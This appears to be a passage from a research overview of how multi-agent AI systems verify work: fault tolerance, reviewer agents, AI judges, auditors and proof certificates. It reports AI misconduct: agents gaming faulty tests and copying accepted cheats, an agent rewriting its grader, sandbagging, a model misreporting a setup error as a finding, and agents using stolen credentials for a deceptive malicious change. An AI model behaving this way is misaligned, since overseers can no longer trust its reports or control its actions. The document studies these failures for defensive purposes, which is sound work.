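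The six "Byzantine" agents, however, ran on a weaker model, GPT-3.5-turbo, and were not attackers. They had the same helpful instructions as the sound agent, which ran on GPT-4o-mini. In the fully connected math test, 62.9% of the agents' initial answers were correct. The sound agent can account for at most 14.3 percentage points of that, so the other six must have been right at least 57% of the time on average. Each task also had only ten questions, which Zheng and colleagues chose because the stronger model did better on them.

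They also tested a method that gives more weight to confident agents. When it estimated confidence from the models' internal states, the groups answered every question correctly, even though only the sound agent was right at first. That is a promising way to find the most competent member of a cooperative group. But when the agents stated their own confidence, fully connected groups answered only 30% of the safety questions correctly. A real attacker could also claim to be completely certain.

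None of this contradicts the theorem, which concerns the worst that faulty members could do. The theorem is also about whether members reach the same answer, not whether that answer is correct.

### One flaw in every copy

A group can tolerate at most *f* members being faulty at the same time. Adding members raises this limit, but it improves reliability only if the new members don't fail together with the old ones. The table shows how often a group has more faulty members than it can tolerate if each member is faulty 1% of the time.

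| Members | Faults tolerated | Too many faults, if independent | Too many faults, if all fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.06% | 1% |
| 7 | 2 | 0.003% | 1% |
| 10 | 3 | 0.0002% | 1% |

Copies of one model can come close to the last column, as the 90% overlap between two copies of Mistral Small showed. An attacker who finds a message that fools the model can fool every copy that reads it. A group of 100 copies could tolerate 33 faults, but if they all read that message, all 100 would be faulty.

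A shared flaw can also do harm without breaking the protocol, as with the two agents assessing a patient's notes. If ten copies of an agent all misread an invoice but report and count their votes correctly, the group approves the wrong payment even though none of them is faulty by the theorem's definition.

Using different models removes only part of this risk. If anyone can join, the group also has to know who controls its members, because one participant can enter enough agents to make up more than a third of the group. Those agents can lie together even if they run on different models.

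## How does one reviewing agent compare with peer review in experiments?

Neither a single reviewing agent nor peer review performs consistently better. In a large controlled comparison, teams in which an orchestrator checked the others' work completed 46.3% of tasks on average, teams whose members debated as equals completed 47.7%, and a single agent working alone completed 46.6%. Results differed much more from one kind of task to another than these averages differ from each other. Peer review in these experiments means agents criticizing one another's work in ordinary language, without the proofs behind formal distributed checking.

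### What a reviewing agent sees

A reviewing agent receives a piece of work and a standard to judge it by. It can usually accept the work or send it back with comments. Xu, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, built a system called VeriMAP that writes the standard before the work begins:

1. A planner splits the task into subtasks and specifies the name and format of every output.
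2. For each subtask, the planner also writes checks. Some are short Python programs. Others are instructions in plain English, which a language model applies when the judgment depends on meaning.
3. An executor does the subtask. It sees its instructions and the outputs of earlier subtasks it needs, but not the original task.
4. A verifier applies the checks. If any check fails, the executor gets the error message or an explanation and tries again, with three attempts by default.
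5. If every attempt fails, the planner studies the record and writes a new plan, and the work restarts from the beginning. The default limit is five rounds, after which VeriMAP reports a failure.

The planner writes a check for each subtask, so the verifier doesn't have to understand the whole task. But the verifier will miss anything the planner didn't think of. If four purchases are separate subtasks and each check covers one purchase, no check covers the total. The planner would have to add a step that receives all four amounts and compares their sum with the budget.

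A math problem shows why it matters which results a check can use. The task was to find a value of *x* that doesn't solve the following equation for any *a*:

(1 + *a*)*x*⁴ + *x*³ − (3*a* + 2)*x*² − 4*a* = 0

Solving for *a* gives a fraction whose denominator is zero at *x* = 2 and *x* = −2. Although both values look right, −2 is wrong because the numerator is also zero there and the equation holds for every *a*. A general verifier given only this step accepted both values. VeriMAP's plan passed the first step's result to a later step, where a Python check caught the mistake.

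Xu and colleagues tested VeriMAP with GPT-4.1 as the planner and the weaker GPT-4o mini in the other roles. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | GPT-4.1 alone | Team without verifier | Team with general verifier | VeriMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research questions | 68.4 | 67.0 | 77.6 | 78.2 |
| Basic coding | 90.2 | 78.9 | 89.0 | 93.9 |
| Hard coding | 36.5 | 28.4 | 28.4 | 40.5 |
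| School math | 91.8 | 57.2 | 87.0 | 93.6 |
| Olympiad math | 40.8 | 21.4 | 29.0 | 41.2 |

Without a verifier, the team did worse than GPT-4.1 alone on every test. VeriMAP did best on all five, though its lead over GPT-4.1 on Olympiad problems was only 0.4 points. The result depends on the planner. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, VeriMAP answered 64.6% of the research questions correctly, compared with 74.2% for a team with no verifier.

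On the hard coding test, the general verifier accepted wrong code in 71.6% of tasks. Its team solved the other 28.4%, so it seems to have accepted every wrong final answer. VeriMAP accepted wrong code in 23.0% of tasks, but it also rejected correct code in 21.6%, which the general verifier never did. Of the Olympiad problems, VeriMAP got 58.8% wrong and accepted a wrong answer on 55.4%. This is partly because executors revise work that fails a check, so the mistakes that remain are mostly ones the checks can't detect.

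### A simple model of review

Suppose each of *n* workers makes an error with probability *p*, and a reviewer catches a share *d* of the errors. The expected number of errors is *np* before the review and

*np*(1 − *d*)

after it. With ten workers, an error rate of 10% and a reviewer who catches 80%, the expected number falls from 1 to 0.2. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, proves a theorem about error amplification along these lines, and finds its qualitative predictions consistent with published benchmarks.

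The formula assumes that the reviewer sees all the work, that someone corrects every error it catches, and that the review adds no new errors. It holds whether or not the workers fail independently, because the expected total is the sum of each worker's expected errors either way. But correlation does change how the errors are spread across runs. If the workers' errors and the reviewer's misses in the example are all independent, 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, of runs end without an error. If either all ten workers make the same mistake or none does, and the reviewer either catches all ten copies or misses them all, 98% of runs end without an error and the other 2% end with ten.

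In a chain, each agent builds on the previous one's output. Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, let *g* be the chance that an agent makes a new error and *ρ* the share of inherited errors that a check catches. If new errors and missed ones are independent, the share of faulty work in a long chain approaches

*g*/(*g* + *ρ* − *gρ*).

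With *g* = 10%, this is 100% if there are no checks, about 12% if the checks catch 80% of inherited errors, and 10% if they catch all of them. That 10% remains because the checks examine what an agent receives and can't catch the error it then makes, so someone has to check the final output separately.

### An orchestrator against peer debate

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five arrangements:

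- **Single agent:** one agent does everything.
- **Independent:** three agents work separately, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them.
- **Peer debate:** three agents discuss the task for three rounds and seek consensus.
- **Orchestrator:** one agent directs three workers and checks their results, for up to five rounds.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the workers, who can also exchange some messages directly.

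They tested all five with nine models on four benchmarks and with eight of those models on two more, for a total of 260 configurations. The task-level error ratio in the table, calculated here from the success rates, is the arrangement's failure rate divided by the single agent's.

| | Single | Independent | Debate | Orchestrator | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 46.6% | 37.0% | 47.7% | 46.3% | 45.2% |
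| Task-level error ratio | 1 | 1.18 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Trace-level error amplification | 1 | 17.2 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| Extra turns | 0 | 58% | 263% | 285% | 515% |

The figures 17.2 and 4.4 are for trace-level amplification, which Kim and colleagues estimated from the text that the agents produced, as a measure of extra work caused by failures of coordination. They make an orchestrator look far safer than no checking, but independent teams can't have got 17 times as many answers wrong as a single agent, which already failed 53% of the time. Kim and colleagues put the task-level ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3, slightly higher than their average success rates imply.

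The trace-level figure is also hard to interpret. Independent agents used only 58% more turns than a single agent, and Kim and colleagues recorded no coordination failures among them because they didn't coordinate. In the simple model, an orchestrator would have to catch 74% of errors to reduce the figure from 17.2 to 4.4. But when Kim and colleagues classified the errors, the rates with an orchestrator were lower than in independent teams by 46% for contradictions, 66% for omissions and 21% for calculation errors. Debate reduced calculation errors by as much and the other two types by somewhat less.

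Amplification didn't predict performance once Kim and colleagues controlled for other factors (*p* = 0.66), although it seemed to matter more on tasks where a single agent did well. This is weak evidence either way, because they had only one amplification value for each of the five arrangements and could hardly separate its effect from those of the arrangements' other differences. A statistical model that used only the language model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36.0% of the variation in held-out results. Adding sixteen more terms, including all the coordination measures, raised this to 37.3%.

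The kind of task mattered much more. The next table shows each arrangement's success rate relative to the single agent's.

| Task | Single agent | Independent | Debate | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +75% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +9% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | +6% | −1% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | −15% | −5% | −3% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −42% | −50% |

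Financial analysis suits a team because agents can study news, company filings and operations at the same time. But crafting an item takes a few steps in a fixed order. One team had one agent look up the recipe, another check the inventory and a third craft the item, although only the third was necessary. On the sixth benchmark, which tested command-line work, independent agents did 2% better than a single agent, and teams with an orchestrator did 19% worse. That benchmark and the software one used only 20 tasks each, so small differences on them are weak evidence.

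Kim and colleagues' best-supported finding is that teams help less when a single agent already does well, with a threshold at a single-agent success rate of about 45%. Their predictive model also identified the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations. But when they later tested it on web research with three newer language models, it wrongly predicted each time that the hybrid would be best. GPT-5.2 did equally well with debate and an orchestrator, Gemini 3.0 Pro did better with debate, and Gemini 3.0 Flash did better with an orchestrator. The newest models in the main study were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025, so the exact percentages probably don't apply to current models.

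The comparison has two other weaknesses. An orchestrator assigns work as well as checking it, so the study can't isolate the effect of checking. The teams with an orchestrator may also have used more computation than the single agents. Kim and colleagues say that every arrangement had the same budget, an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, but they report about three times as many successes per token for single agents as for these teams, even though both succeeded equally often.

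### One inspector or a team of critics

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of review more directly in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. They made one agent unreliable in each of six existing multi-agent systems, either by rewriting the agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or by using a program to insert errors into its messages. The tasks were coding, math, translation and judging texts, and the models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

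Performance fell by 23.7% in teams that passed work down a chain, by 10.5% in teams of equals, and by 5.5% in hierarchies, where a higher-level agent saw several versions of the answer. But the comparison included only two systems of each kind. One of the chains and one of the teams of equals did only coding, which suffered most from errors, so the comparison may exaggerate the advantage of hierarchies.

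Huang and colleagues then tried two remedies. They either told every agent that it could challenge the work it received or added an inspector that intercepted and corrected all messages. The table shows the percentage of coding problems solved by a chain of three agents. The chain solved 76.2% when nothing was wrong.

| Fault | No remedy | All agents may challenge | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
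| Rewritten instructions | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Errors inserted into messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

The inspector did better against one fault, and mutual challenges did better against the other. Each difference amounts to about six or seven of the 164 problems, so neither remedy is clearly superior. Using both recovered 96.4% of the performance lost to rewritten instructions. The share of errors the reviewers caught may be different, since an error may not affect the result and an agent may solve a problem in another way.

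The large gain from changing the instructions suggests that the agents could already find many of the errors, but their roles hadn't included looking for them. Shen and colleagues saw something similar in their simulated companies, where agents with narrow roles did only their own part. Reviewers can also be easy to fool. All six systems could accept faulty code if it contained a false comment that the bug had already been fixed.

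A hub that misses an error can make matters worse. *From Spark to Fire* models how errors spread through a team, with *β* as the rate at which an error passes along a link and *δ* as the rate at which agents recover from it. An error initially grows if

*βρ*(*A*) > *δ*,

where *ρ*(*A*) is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of links, a measure of how well connected the team is. In the experiments of *From Spark to Fire* (2026), errors quickly reached nearly everyone in teams with a hub and built up more slowly in decentralized ones. This doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues' results, because a central agent can stop an error for the whole team if it notices it, and otherwise can pass it to everyone.

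*From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) measures how each agent responds to errors in its input and combines these measurements to predict how strongly errors will spread. The predictions captured the relative strength of spreading across several models and workflows, which could help a developer decide where to put a reviewer.

### How many failures come from poor checking?

Cemri, Pan and colleagues studied failed teams of agents in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes their taxonomy as covering 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, with 14 kinds of failure in three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and task verification. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) uses the taxonomy to attribute 23.5% of failures to verification, 32.3% to misalignment and 44.2% to system design. The exact verification share deserves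 little weight, since *Maat* (2026) warns that the taxonomy's percentages differ between revisions. The share also depends on how researchers assign blame, because any error in the final result got past every check and could be counted as a verification failure.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* also compares failed runs with successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, agents wrongly approved faulty output in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. The figures were 83% and 43% for Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% for GPT-OSS-120B. Part of this gap follows almost by definition, since an agent that submits a wrong answer as finished has wrongly approved it. More surprisingly, agents also approved faulty output in about half of the successful runs with Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B.

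*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) extends the taxonomy to agents that work for different people and keep private information. One of its categories is "detection without consequence", in which an agent finds a problem but nothing changes as a result. The OpenAI incident is a human example, since staff had noticed the agents' message board weeks before the attack.

Peer review and chains seem prone to different mistakes. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting question on which mutual criticism suppressed a correct minority view. On another, a chain of agents produced a confident forecast because the later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. Each is a single case, but *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports a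 related pattern in which large models agreed almost completely and corrected very few errors, while small models stayed more independent. If that holds generally, peer review could become less useful as models improve.

### Rejected work can still spread

A reviewer can reject almost all bad work and still not stop other agents from copying it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Vaid told the agents not to write code just for the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. Some agents cheated by making the faulty test pass anyway. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, most running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

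When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, with labels showing whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The effect varied between models. One accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1 agents and from 17% to 58% for gpt-5.6-terra agents. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

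In one experiment, a language-model reviewer read the code and assigned the labels. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always labeled as rejected, 59 (34%) cheated themselves. It's hard to tell how much of this cheating came from seeing a rejected cheat, because Vaid describes no comparison group for this experiment. In other experiments with an empty record, 33% to 44% of agents cheated if their instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 6% cheated without that sentence.

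Experiments that changed only the label give clearer evidence. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater. Most agents also copied a cheat labeled as rejected. Vaid suggests that agents copy because an accepted cheat signals permission and because any cheat in the record shows them a method that works. A rejection removes the permission, but agents can still see the method.

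Whether the reviewer succeeded depends on the property it was supposed to protect. It did very well at keeping cheats from being accepted. But it could not ensure that no agent cheated at all, because it judged each cheat only after the fact, and rejected cheats stayed where other agents could learn from them.

Warnings from peers helped, especially early. When the record contained one unlabeled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 12 of 80 did, and after two warnings, only 2 did. But when the record labeled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning. Where the message appeared also mattered, as an honest agent's note in the record, above its own code, made almost no difference.

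Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbors. One agent in each network was set up to always cheat. Three rounds after the first cheats became visible, 30% of agents were cheating if the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% if they posted warnings. In these networks, the cheating didn't carry over to the next problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

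These results suggest that a reviewer should control both what counts as finished and what teammates can read. Vaid recommends labeling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and sending the team warnings before then. A system could also remove rejected work from the shared record, but these experiments didn't test whether that would stop it from spreading.

### Finishing the task or keeping the rules

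Most of these studies measure whether teams complete their tasks, not whether they comply with a system-wide property. Xu et al., Kim et al. and Huang et al. all scored the quality of the results. By that standard, a purchasing team could count as a success if it bought everything on its list but overspent its budget, and as a failure if it stopped at the limit. Vaid did measure rule-breaking, but whether an agent had cheated could be determined from its own code alone.

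Failure taxonomies have a similar gap. Khan notes that they largely lack conflicts over shared data because current benchmarks rarely make agents compete for the same data, so this gap is not evidence that such conflicts are rare. A more direct test would give the same shared budget to teams with a reviewing agent, with peer review and with a central service, and count how often each team overspends.

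## What happens when the verifier itself is wrong?

If every agent acts on one verifier's verdict, a mistake by that verifier affects them all. A second verifier helps only if it fails on different cases, and AI verifiers often fail on the same ones. The strongest protection is evidence that a small program can check, because then it doesn't matter who produced it. But this works only for properties that someone can state exactly.

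### One verdict for a hundred agents

Suppose 100 agents receive the same bad plan, and a checker wrongly approves such a plan 1% of the time. On average, one agent acts on the plan, whether the agents share a checker or each has its own. If separate checkers fail independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one agent acts and practically no chance that half of them do. With a shared checker, there is instead a 99% chance that no agent acts and a 1% chance that all 100 do.

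A shared verifier is therefore better for a rule that a single agent can break for the whole group, such as keeping a password secret. Separate checkers are better when the main danger is that all the agents act at once, for example by selling the same asset. The difference shrinks if the separate checkers all run on the same model, since they may then fail together.

A verifier outage also affects every agent at once. The developer has to decide in advance whether agents stop or go ahead unchecked when the verifier doesn't respond. Stopping keeps the rule enforced, but it lets one broken component halt the whole team. If agents go ahead instead, an attacker has a reason to overload the verifier, since that would turn off the checks.

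An attacker who takes over the verifier can approve anything. One false approval can do harm well beyond the agent that received it, because agents tend to copy cheats they have seen accepted.

A verifier can even make a team less safe if the agents stop checking for themselves. Suppose each of four agents independently notices half of all bad plans. Together they miss one in 16, or about 6%. Adding a verifier that catches 90% reduces this to about 0.6% if the agents keep checking. If they leave the checking to the verifier, 10% get through, more than without it. Psychologists have documented this complacency in people who supervise automated systems. The evidence for language-model agents is indirect. In Huang and colleagues' tests, agents caught far more errors when their instructions allowed them to challenge the work they received.

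### Four things to trust

Anyone who relies on a verdict trusts the specification, the evidence, the checking procedure and the party that runs it. A central service that protects the purchasing agents' budget of 100 can go wrong in any one of these while the other three are sound.

| Object of trust | How the budget check can fail |
|---|---|
| Specification | The limit covers prices but leaves out delivery charges |
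| Evidence | An agent pays from an account the service can't see |
| Checking procedure | The service compares two requests with the same balance before reserving money for either |
| Party that runs it | An employee ignores the alarm, or raises the limit for a favored agent |

Fixing one of these problems does not fix the others. For example, a proof that the service adds correctly would not catch a payment that never reached it, and better detection software would not have changed the OpenAI staff's decision to let the flagged run continue.

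### AI judges and models like themselves

People can't read everything agents produce, so developers increasingly use one model to check another. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the cost of automating work is falling much faster than the cost of having people verify it, which makes AI verifiers tempting. They warn that such verifiers create false confidence because their blind spots are correlated with those of the models they check. Their model of the economy is theoretical, but other researchers have measured the correlation.

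Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from the problem that accurate models agree often even if they have nothing in common. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both be wrong on 1%, so they match on 82% by chance. A simple measure of similarity corrects for this:

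κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two models actually match on 91% of questions, κ is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. Independent models score 0, and models that always match score 1. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for each model's confidence.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models to questions from a set of 8,707. The judges had no answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this is legitimate, because a capable judge resembles other capable models, which deserve high scores. After they controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rated the smaller Qwen2.5-7B above Llama-3.1-70B, by 71% to 67%. On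 the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

The study found a correlation but can't separate two possible causes: a preference for familiar style, as the word "favor" may suggest, and gaps in knowledge that the judge shares with the model it grades. If a judge without an answer key would give the same wrong answer itself, it will mark that answer as right. A better prompt might fix a stylistic bias, but correcting for shared gaps takes outside information, such as an answer key or a test.

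Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models on two multiple-choice benchmarks. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Harder questions accounted for little of this trend. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Kim and colleagues also found that larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. Both studies are from 2025, so they can't show whether the trend has continued in the current generation of models.

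Models also overrate their own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on regular tasks at the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of employees, and models preferred their own output to better work by people. An agent with that bias is a poor judge of when its work is finished.

A checker can corrupt its own evidence, as happened in an earlier round of those tests. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Because the conclusion followed from the data, a second reader who saw only the results could easily have missed the error in the setup.

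### The agents that investigated the agents

The investigation of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident was a much harder test of AI verifiers. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Semafor compares the total to 10,000 typical novels. Three people had six days at OpenAI's offices, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents, which often managed layers of further agents, looked for patterns and picked out short passages for the people to inspect. The analysis used about $400,000 of computing and produced well over a thousand pages.

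Wijk and colleagues call their analysts "often-unreliable" and describe three problems. The first was plain error. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The investigators expect that other errors remain.

The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent, running the same model, reviewed the case and made the assessment less accurate by suggesting that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

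Finally, the investigators had no protection against analysis agents that lied. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model was partly investigating copies of itself. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote that the analysis agents were about as capable as the agents they studied. The investigators saw no sign of lying but weren't confident they would have detected it.

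To test their method of reconstructing when each action happened, the investigators compared its results with 20 exact timestamps from OpenAI's systems. They also traced 100 randomly chosen messages back to the transcripts and estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Counts and times that passed these tests deserve more confidence than the analysis agents' summaries of motives, which the investigators often couldn't read deeply enough to confirm.

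The investigators also depended on the company they were investigating. OpenAI supplied the transcripts and computing, set the date range, and could remove non-public information from the report, so readers would have had to rely on OpenAI's evidence even if the analysis agents had been perfect. The investigators took no payment, and they say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

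The investigators believe a person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors. But they also believe they couldn't have read so much without AI in the time they had, so the errors don't mean they should have done without it.

### How many cases does an AI auditor catch?

The investigation had no complete list of the misconduct to check against, so nobody can say what share of it the analysts found. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) gave five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Opus 4.8, transcripts in which METR's human reviewers had already marked cases of misbehavior. METR had collected the transcripts from agents working on its test tasks.

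An auditor can catch more misbehavior by flagging more transcripts, but it then raises more false alarms. Hall and Thompson compared auditor models at the point where they wrongly flagged 5% of honest transcripts. The best auditors caught nearly all cases of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a high score, and about 80% of sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. In one case of reward hacking, an agent rewrote its grading function so that every answer would pass, and all the auditors recognized this as cheating.

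These rates look good until the auditor has to search for something rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 transcripts contain sandbagging:

| | Sandbagging | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 495 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,405 |

Someone would have to read 575 flagged transcripts to find 80 real cases, and 20 would still get through. Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors aren't suitable where it is very important to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehavior is. If *q* is the share of transcripts flagged, *d* the share of real cases caught and *f* the false-alarm rate, the estimated share of bad transcripts is

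(*q* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

Here that gives (0.0575 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) = 1%, which is the true rate, even though most flags are false. But when misbehavior is rare, the estimate is sensitive to small errors in the false-alarm rate. If the false-alarm rate on new transcripts were actually 6%, the auditor would flag 6.74%, and the same formula would give 2.3%, more than twice the true figure. A company would need to remeasure the false-alarm rate whenever its agents or their tasks changed.

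The sandbagging cases were also partly artificial, because researchers typically produced them by telling a model to sabotage its task and then deleting that instruction from its reasoning. And the auditors judged individual agents, but a system-wide violation may be spread over many transcripts that each look honest.

Hall and Thompson also tried Fable 5 and Opus 5, but both models refused to label the transcripts. The researchers suspect a different prompt would have solved this. In a live system, such a refusal would be an outage, and a company could first encounter it on the day it upgraded its verifier.

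### Evidence that a small program can check

A certificate reduces the need to trust the party that did the work. George Necula developed an influential version, called proof-carrying code, in the 1990s for computers that run programs from strangers:

1. The receiving computer publishes a safety policy, such as "the program never reads memory outside its own area."
2. A small program on the receiving computer derives a logical formula from the stranger's code. If the formula is true, the code obeys the policy.
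3. The stranger supplies a proof of that formula along with the code.
4. The receiving computer checks the proof line by line and runs the code only if every line is valid.

Checking the proof is routine, even though finding it may be hard. If someone alters the code in transit, the computer derives a different formula, and the old proof will normally fail. The proof could still succeed if the altered code also obeys the policy, but in that case the alteration does no harm. The receiver has to trust only the policy, the program that derives the formula and the proof checker. The method can't help if the policy leaves out something important, and someone still has to find a proof.

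Language-model agents have made proofs much easier to find. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents under one researcher wrote in 11 days. Linford (2026) writes in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* that the company's new model produced a machine-checkable proof in 30 hours in November.

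A proof checker avoids almost all the problems of AI reviewers. Agents divide a long proof into lemmas, which are intermediate results, and an agent that uses a lemma needs to know its statement but not how another agent proved it. The checker examines every lemma. If all the agents share a mistaken belief, the checker still rejects every attempt to prove it. An agent that wants to cheat has no reviewer to persuade, and nobody has to read the agents' transcripts to know that the result is correct.

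A reader still has to check that the agents proved the right statement and used only accepted axioms. Checking the statement is easy for Fermat's theorem, which fits on one line: for any whole number *n* above 2, there are no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* with *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*. If the formal version also assumed that *a* and *b* were equal, the proof could be valid and much easier, but it would not prove Fermat's theorem. A statement about complicated software may depend on hundreds of definitions, and a mistake in any of them can change its meaning.

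Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues noted in *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020) that people had found about one critical bug per year in Coq, a widely used proof checker. But a proof is a file that anyone can check again, so an independently written second checker can catch such a bug. It is much harder to arrange an independent check of a language model's judgment.

Another advantage of mathematics over budgets is that it needs no evidence from the world. A certificate can show that four listed purchases cost no more than 100 in total, but not that the list is complete.

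### Two provers who disagree

Some calculations are too long for the verifier to repeat, and nobody has supplied a proof. Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum showed in *Practical Delegation of Computation Using Multiple Servers* (2011) that a weak verifier can still get the right answer from two powerful provers if at least one is honest, without knowing which. If the provers agree, the verifier accepts their answer. If they disagree, it finds the point where they diverged:

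1. The verifier asks each prover for a fingerprint of the program's state halfway through. This is a short code that a prover can't match with a different state in practice.
2. If the fingerprints match, the disagreement began in the second half of the calculation. Otherwise it began in the first half.
3. The verifier keeps halving the disputed part until it reaches a single step that both provers started from the same state but finished differently.
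4. It carries out that step itself and sees which prover was wrong.

A calculation with a million steps needs about 20 halvings. For instance, the two provers might compute the total spending of thousands of agents from a million log entries. A verifier that could never read the whole log would have to add only one entry itself.

The method fails if both provers give the same wrong answer, because the verifier then has no dispute to examine. This would happen without any conspiracy if two companies ran copies of the same faulty program. The provers must also be able to reproduce every step exactly. With fixed settings, they might manage this for a language model's output, but they would show only that the model produced a certain verdict, not that the verdict was correct.

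In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a similar contest for questions that no program can settle. Two models argue, each trying to expose the weakest point in the other's case, until a person can judge what remains. Because a person makes the final judgment, the guarantee is weaker than the one for calculations.

### Records that anyone can recompute

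If everyone can repeat the check, nobody has to trust the party that usually runs it. For example, each purchasing agent could post a signed record of every payment to a public log. Any agent could then add up the total and catch an arithmetic mistake by the service that guards the budget.

Kroehl (2026), in *Trust Without Trusting*, proposes such a system for marketplaces and groups of companies that set rules for outside agents. Outsiders often can't tell whether the owner of a marketplace follows its own published rules. Under Kroehl's protocol, anyone can recompute a yes-or-no signal from public data about the parties that rely on those rules. The signal is positive only if all of these conditions hold:

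- A minimum time has passed since the thresholds became public, so that others could object.
- Enough parties take part, after a filter for fake identities.
- The parties belong to enough independent clusters.
- No single party has more than a set share of the votes.
- No single cluster has more than a set share of the total.

One participant could manipulate a simple headcount by inventing identities until the count was high enough. The protocol therefore determines independence from the pattern of endorsements between parties, whatever they claim about themselves. A thousand invented identities that endorse only one another would form one large cluster.

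Kroehl says the main difficulty is the oracle problem, in which whoever measures the inputs becomes the new party to trust. Kroehl proposes computing everything from records on a public ledger, which removes the need to trust whoever runs the calculation. But if an agent never records a payment, everyone who repeats the calculation will get the same wrong total. The evidence for the protocol is also thin so far. Kroehl's company has run the underlying identity system since March 2026, but the protocol is at the planning stage. The company also runs the only reference registry, so the system still has a central party.

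### When nobody can state the property exactly

"No collusion" can't be stated in one line the way Fermat's theorem can. A marketplace could replace it with a rule that a program can check, such as "sellers exchange no private messages." But Anthropic's agents matched their prices through the public listings board, which would not break that rule. "No price is more than 5% above cost" would punish a seller whose product is scarce, and it would miss sellers who divide up the customers between them. Even a flawless proof that the sellers follow either rule could show little about whether they collude, because nearly all the difficulty is in choosing the rule.

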